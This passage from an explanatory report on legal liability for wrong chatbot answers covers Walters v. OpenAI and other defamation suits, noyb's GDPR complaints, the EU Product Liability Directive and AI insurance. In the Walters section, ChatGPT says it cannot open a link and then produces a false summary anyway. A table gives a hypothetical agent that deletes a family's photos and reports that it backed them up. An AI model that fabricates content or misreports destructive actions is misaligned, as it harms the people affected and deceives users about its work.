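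That may be right for invented cases, which an opponent can look up in minutes. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch. Many lower-court decisions also never become public. The barrister Matthew Lee's count of UK AI hallucination cases reached 100 in October, including suspected ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Counts of AI errors can also contain this kind of mistake. Another tracker, by Axis Intelligence, listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident, although its rules exclude judgments that don't establish where false citations came from. The entry accurately quoted the lawyer's denial.

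### When a chatbot accuses somebody

The people a chatbot describes may never have used it or agreed to its terms. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first major American ruling on defamation by a chatbot.

Mark Walters is a radio host who supports gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link to the document instead, it replied that it couldn't open links, then produced a summary anyway, in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

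Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. First, she found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact, because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't read the document. Second, Walters hadn't shown fault. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned about those that remained, and Cason refused to treat releasing a fallible system as negligence in itself. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Third, Walters had suffered no harm, so he wasn't entitled to damages.

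The disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI but didn't give it immunity. Riehl was unusually well informed, had received a specific warning minutes earlier, and then checked the answer. Someone who reads a confident answer at the top of a page of search results may get no specific warning and may not check, and the experiments on general warnings suggest that many people ignore them.

A later suit has stronger facts on damage. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over AI search summaries that falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove those losses, Google can't rely on the third ground in *Walters*, and the customers who believed the summary also weaken the first ground. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year because its AI had falsely linked him to the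 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled within months, so no court ruled on his claim.

German law has been less favourable to developers. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for a false claim that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). That claim was publicly accessible, whereas only Riehl saw the false claim about Walters.

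### The GDPR's accuracy principle

People in the EU can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong. It protects people, not companies, so a business like Wolf River couldn't use it.

In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that blocking certain information from appearing would also affect other information about the person. The right to correction is hard to apply to language models. When a model doesn't know a birthday, it tends to guess, and there may be no stored date to correct as there would be in a database.

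In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, over a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model.

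A general warning is a weaker defence under the GDPR than it was in *Walters*. In May 2024 a taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded that telling users about ChatGPT's unreliability helps with transparency but isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. The positions differ because a defamation court considers how a reader would have understood the statement, while the GDPR requires the data to be accurate.

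A complaint to a regulator can lead to an order or a fine, but the fine doesn't go to the victim, who has to go to court for compensation. The GDPR covers distress as well as financial loss, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that the claimant must prove some actual damage, not just a breach of the rules.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has also updated its rules on defective products. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it wasn't careless. The Hangzhou court declined to apply this kind of strict liability.

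The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A product is also presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a missing accuracy test could therefore help an injured person win.

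A manufacturer can't exclude this liability through its terms of use. But the directive covers only some kinds of loss.

| Wrong output | Loss | Does the directive cover this type of loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical software labels a patient with pneumonia as healthy | Injury | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's photos and reports that it backed them up | Private data | Yes |
| A home assistant gives wrong wiring instructions and a fire follows | Damage to a home | Yes |
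| A shop's agent invents a 60-day return period | $180 | No, because it is purely financial |
| A consultant's report relies on invented sources | The client's fee | No, because it is purely financial |
| A chatbot falsely accuses somebody of a crime | Reputation | No, unless it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

Most of the losses from ordinary chatbots are in the bottom half of this table. Victims have to rely on contract, negligence, consumer or defamation law instead, and these laws differ from country to country. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in such claims, but dropped the proposal in 2025.

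Even if the loss qualifies, the parties may dispute whether the software was defective. Under the directive's preamble, information isn't a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book, for example. A developer might argue that a false answer about wiring is just information, like a mistake in a DIY manual. The claimant would reply that a system built to answer questions is defective if its answers are dangerously wrong. The claimant's argument seems stronger for software sold to give safety advice than for a general chatbot, but courts will have to decide.

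The directive applies mainly to those who make and supply products. A hospital that only uses the X-ray classifier isn't its manufacturer, so a patient suing the hospital must still rely on national law, which usually means proving that its staff were careless.

### Who insures a wrong answer?

A company that has to pay for an AI system's wrong answer may not be able to recover the cost from its insurer. Most businesses have a general liability policy, which covers claims for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation in advertising. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use optional standard wording from the Insurance Services Office to exclude generative AI from these policies. One version excludes all three kinds of claim, and another excludes only the third.

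These exclusions have a limited effect on claims over wrong answers, because general liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's. Businesses that give advice normally insure against that risk with professional liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for those policies, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Under such a clause, a single AI-formatted footnote could put a consultancy's cover in doubt. Lawyers' malpractice policies also commonly exclude fines and court sanctions.

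Other insurers sell coverage for these losses. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained insurance linked to its AIUC-1 certificate that covers losses from hallucinations. The certificate's tests give the insurer some evidence about the agents before it sets a price. Armilla, a Canadian company whose policies are backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a system itself and pays when its performance falls below an agreed level. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%.

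That design insures against the chatbot performing worse than expected, not against every error. Such a chatbot was expected to get 500 of 10,000 answers wrong. If it gets 1,500 wrong, the policy applies to the extra 1,000. An insurer can't sensibly cover the first 500 because they are close to certain, so the premium would have to equal the expected loss plus the insurer's costs. The company can reduce those errors with better checks or set money aside for the losses.

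To price the rest, an insurer needs to know how often the system is wrong on the customer's own questions, how much a typical error costs, and how quickly someone would notice a change. A well-run deployer already has most of these figures.

The terms of an insurance policy can matter as much as its price. Suppose an expired policy document leads the shop's agent to promise 1,000 customers a $180 refund, and the shop pays all of them, losing $180,000. Its insurance has a $1,000 deductible per claim. If the insurer treats each refund as a separate claim, it pays nothing, because each refund is below the deductible. If it treats the expired document as one event, it pays $179,000. Insurers also face the risk of many customers claiming at once, because a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of companies on the same day.

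### Does liability reward good controls?

Good controls help in court when the claimant has to prove carelessness. OpenAI's work on reducing errors helped it in *Walters*, and the Chinese developer benefited from its accuracy measures. A shop that could produce results from testing its agent against its returns policy would be in a better position than Air Canada, which offered no evidence that it had taken care. Air Canada also produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare was, so Rivers accepted the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

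These courts also gave credit for warnings, which cost almost nothing and seem to do little for the people who read them. If a notice under every answer protects a developer nearly as well as a lower error rate, the developer has little legal reason to pay for reducing errors. Courts could address this problem by asking for evidence that a warning changed what users did.

Small losses weaken the incentive further. Suppose 5% of the shop's refund answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs a customer $180, an average of $9 per answer. A $4 review that catches 60% of the errors prevents $5.40 of harm per answer, so it is worth doing. But if only one in 20 affected customers claims the money back, the review saves the shop just 27 cents in claims per answer. A shop that cares only about legal claims will skip it. Strict liability wouldn't change this much, because the shop still wouldn't pay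 customers who never claim.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and pursued the claim for 15 months to recover C$812.02. Most people wouldn't go to that trouble, and some couldn't prove their claim because they didn't keep a copy of the chat. A customer who believes the shop's agent when it wrongly says a warranty has expired may just buy a new battery. That customer has no reason to complain, so no court, insurer or manager hears about the error unless the shop checks its own logs.
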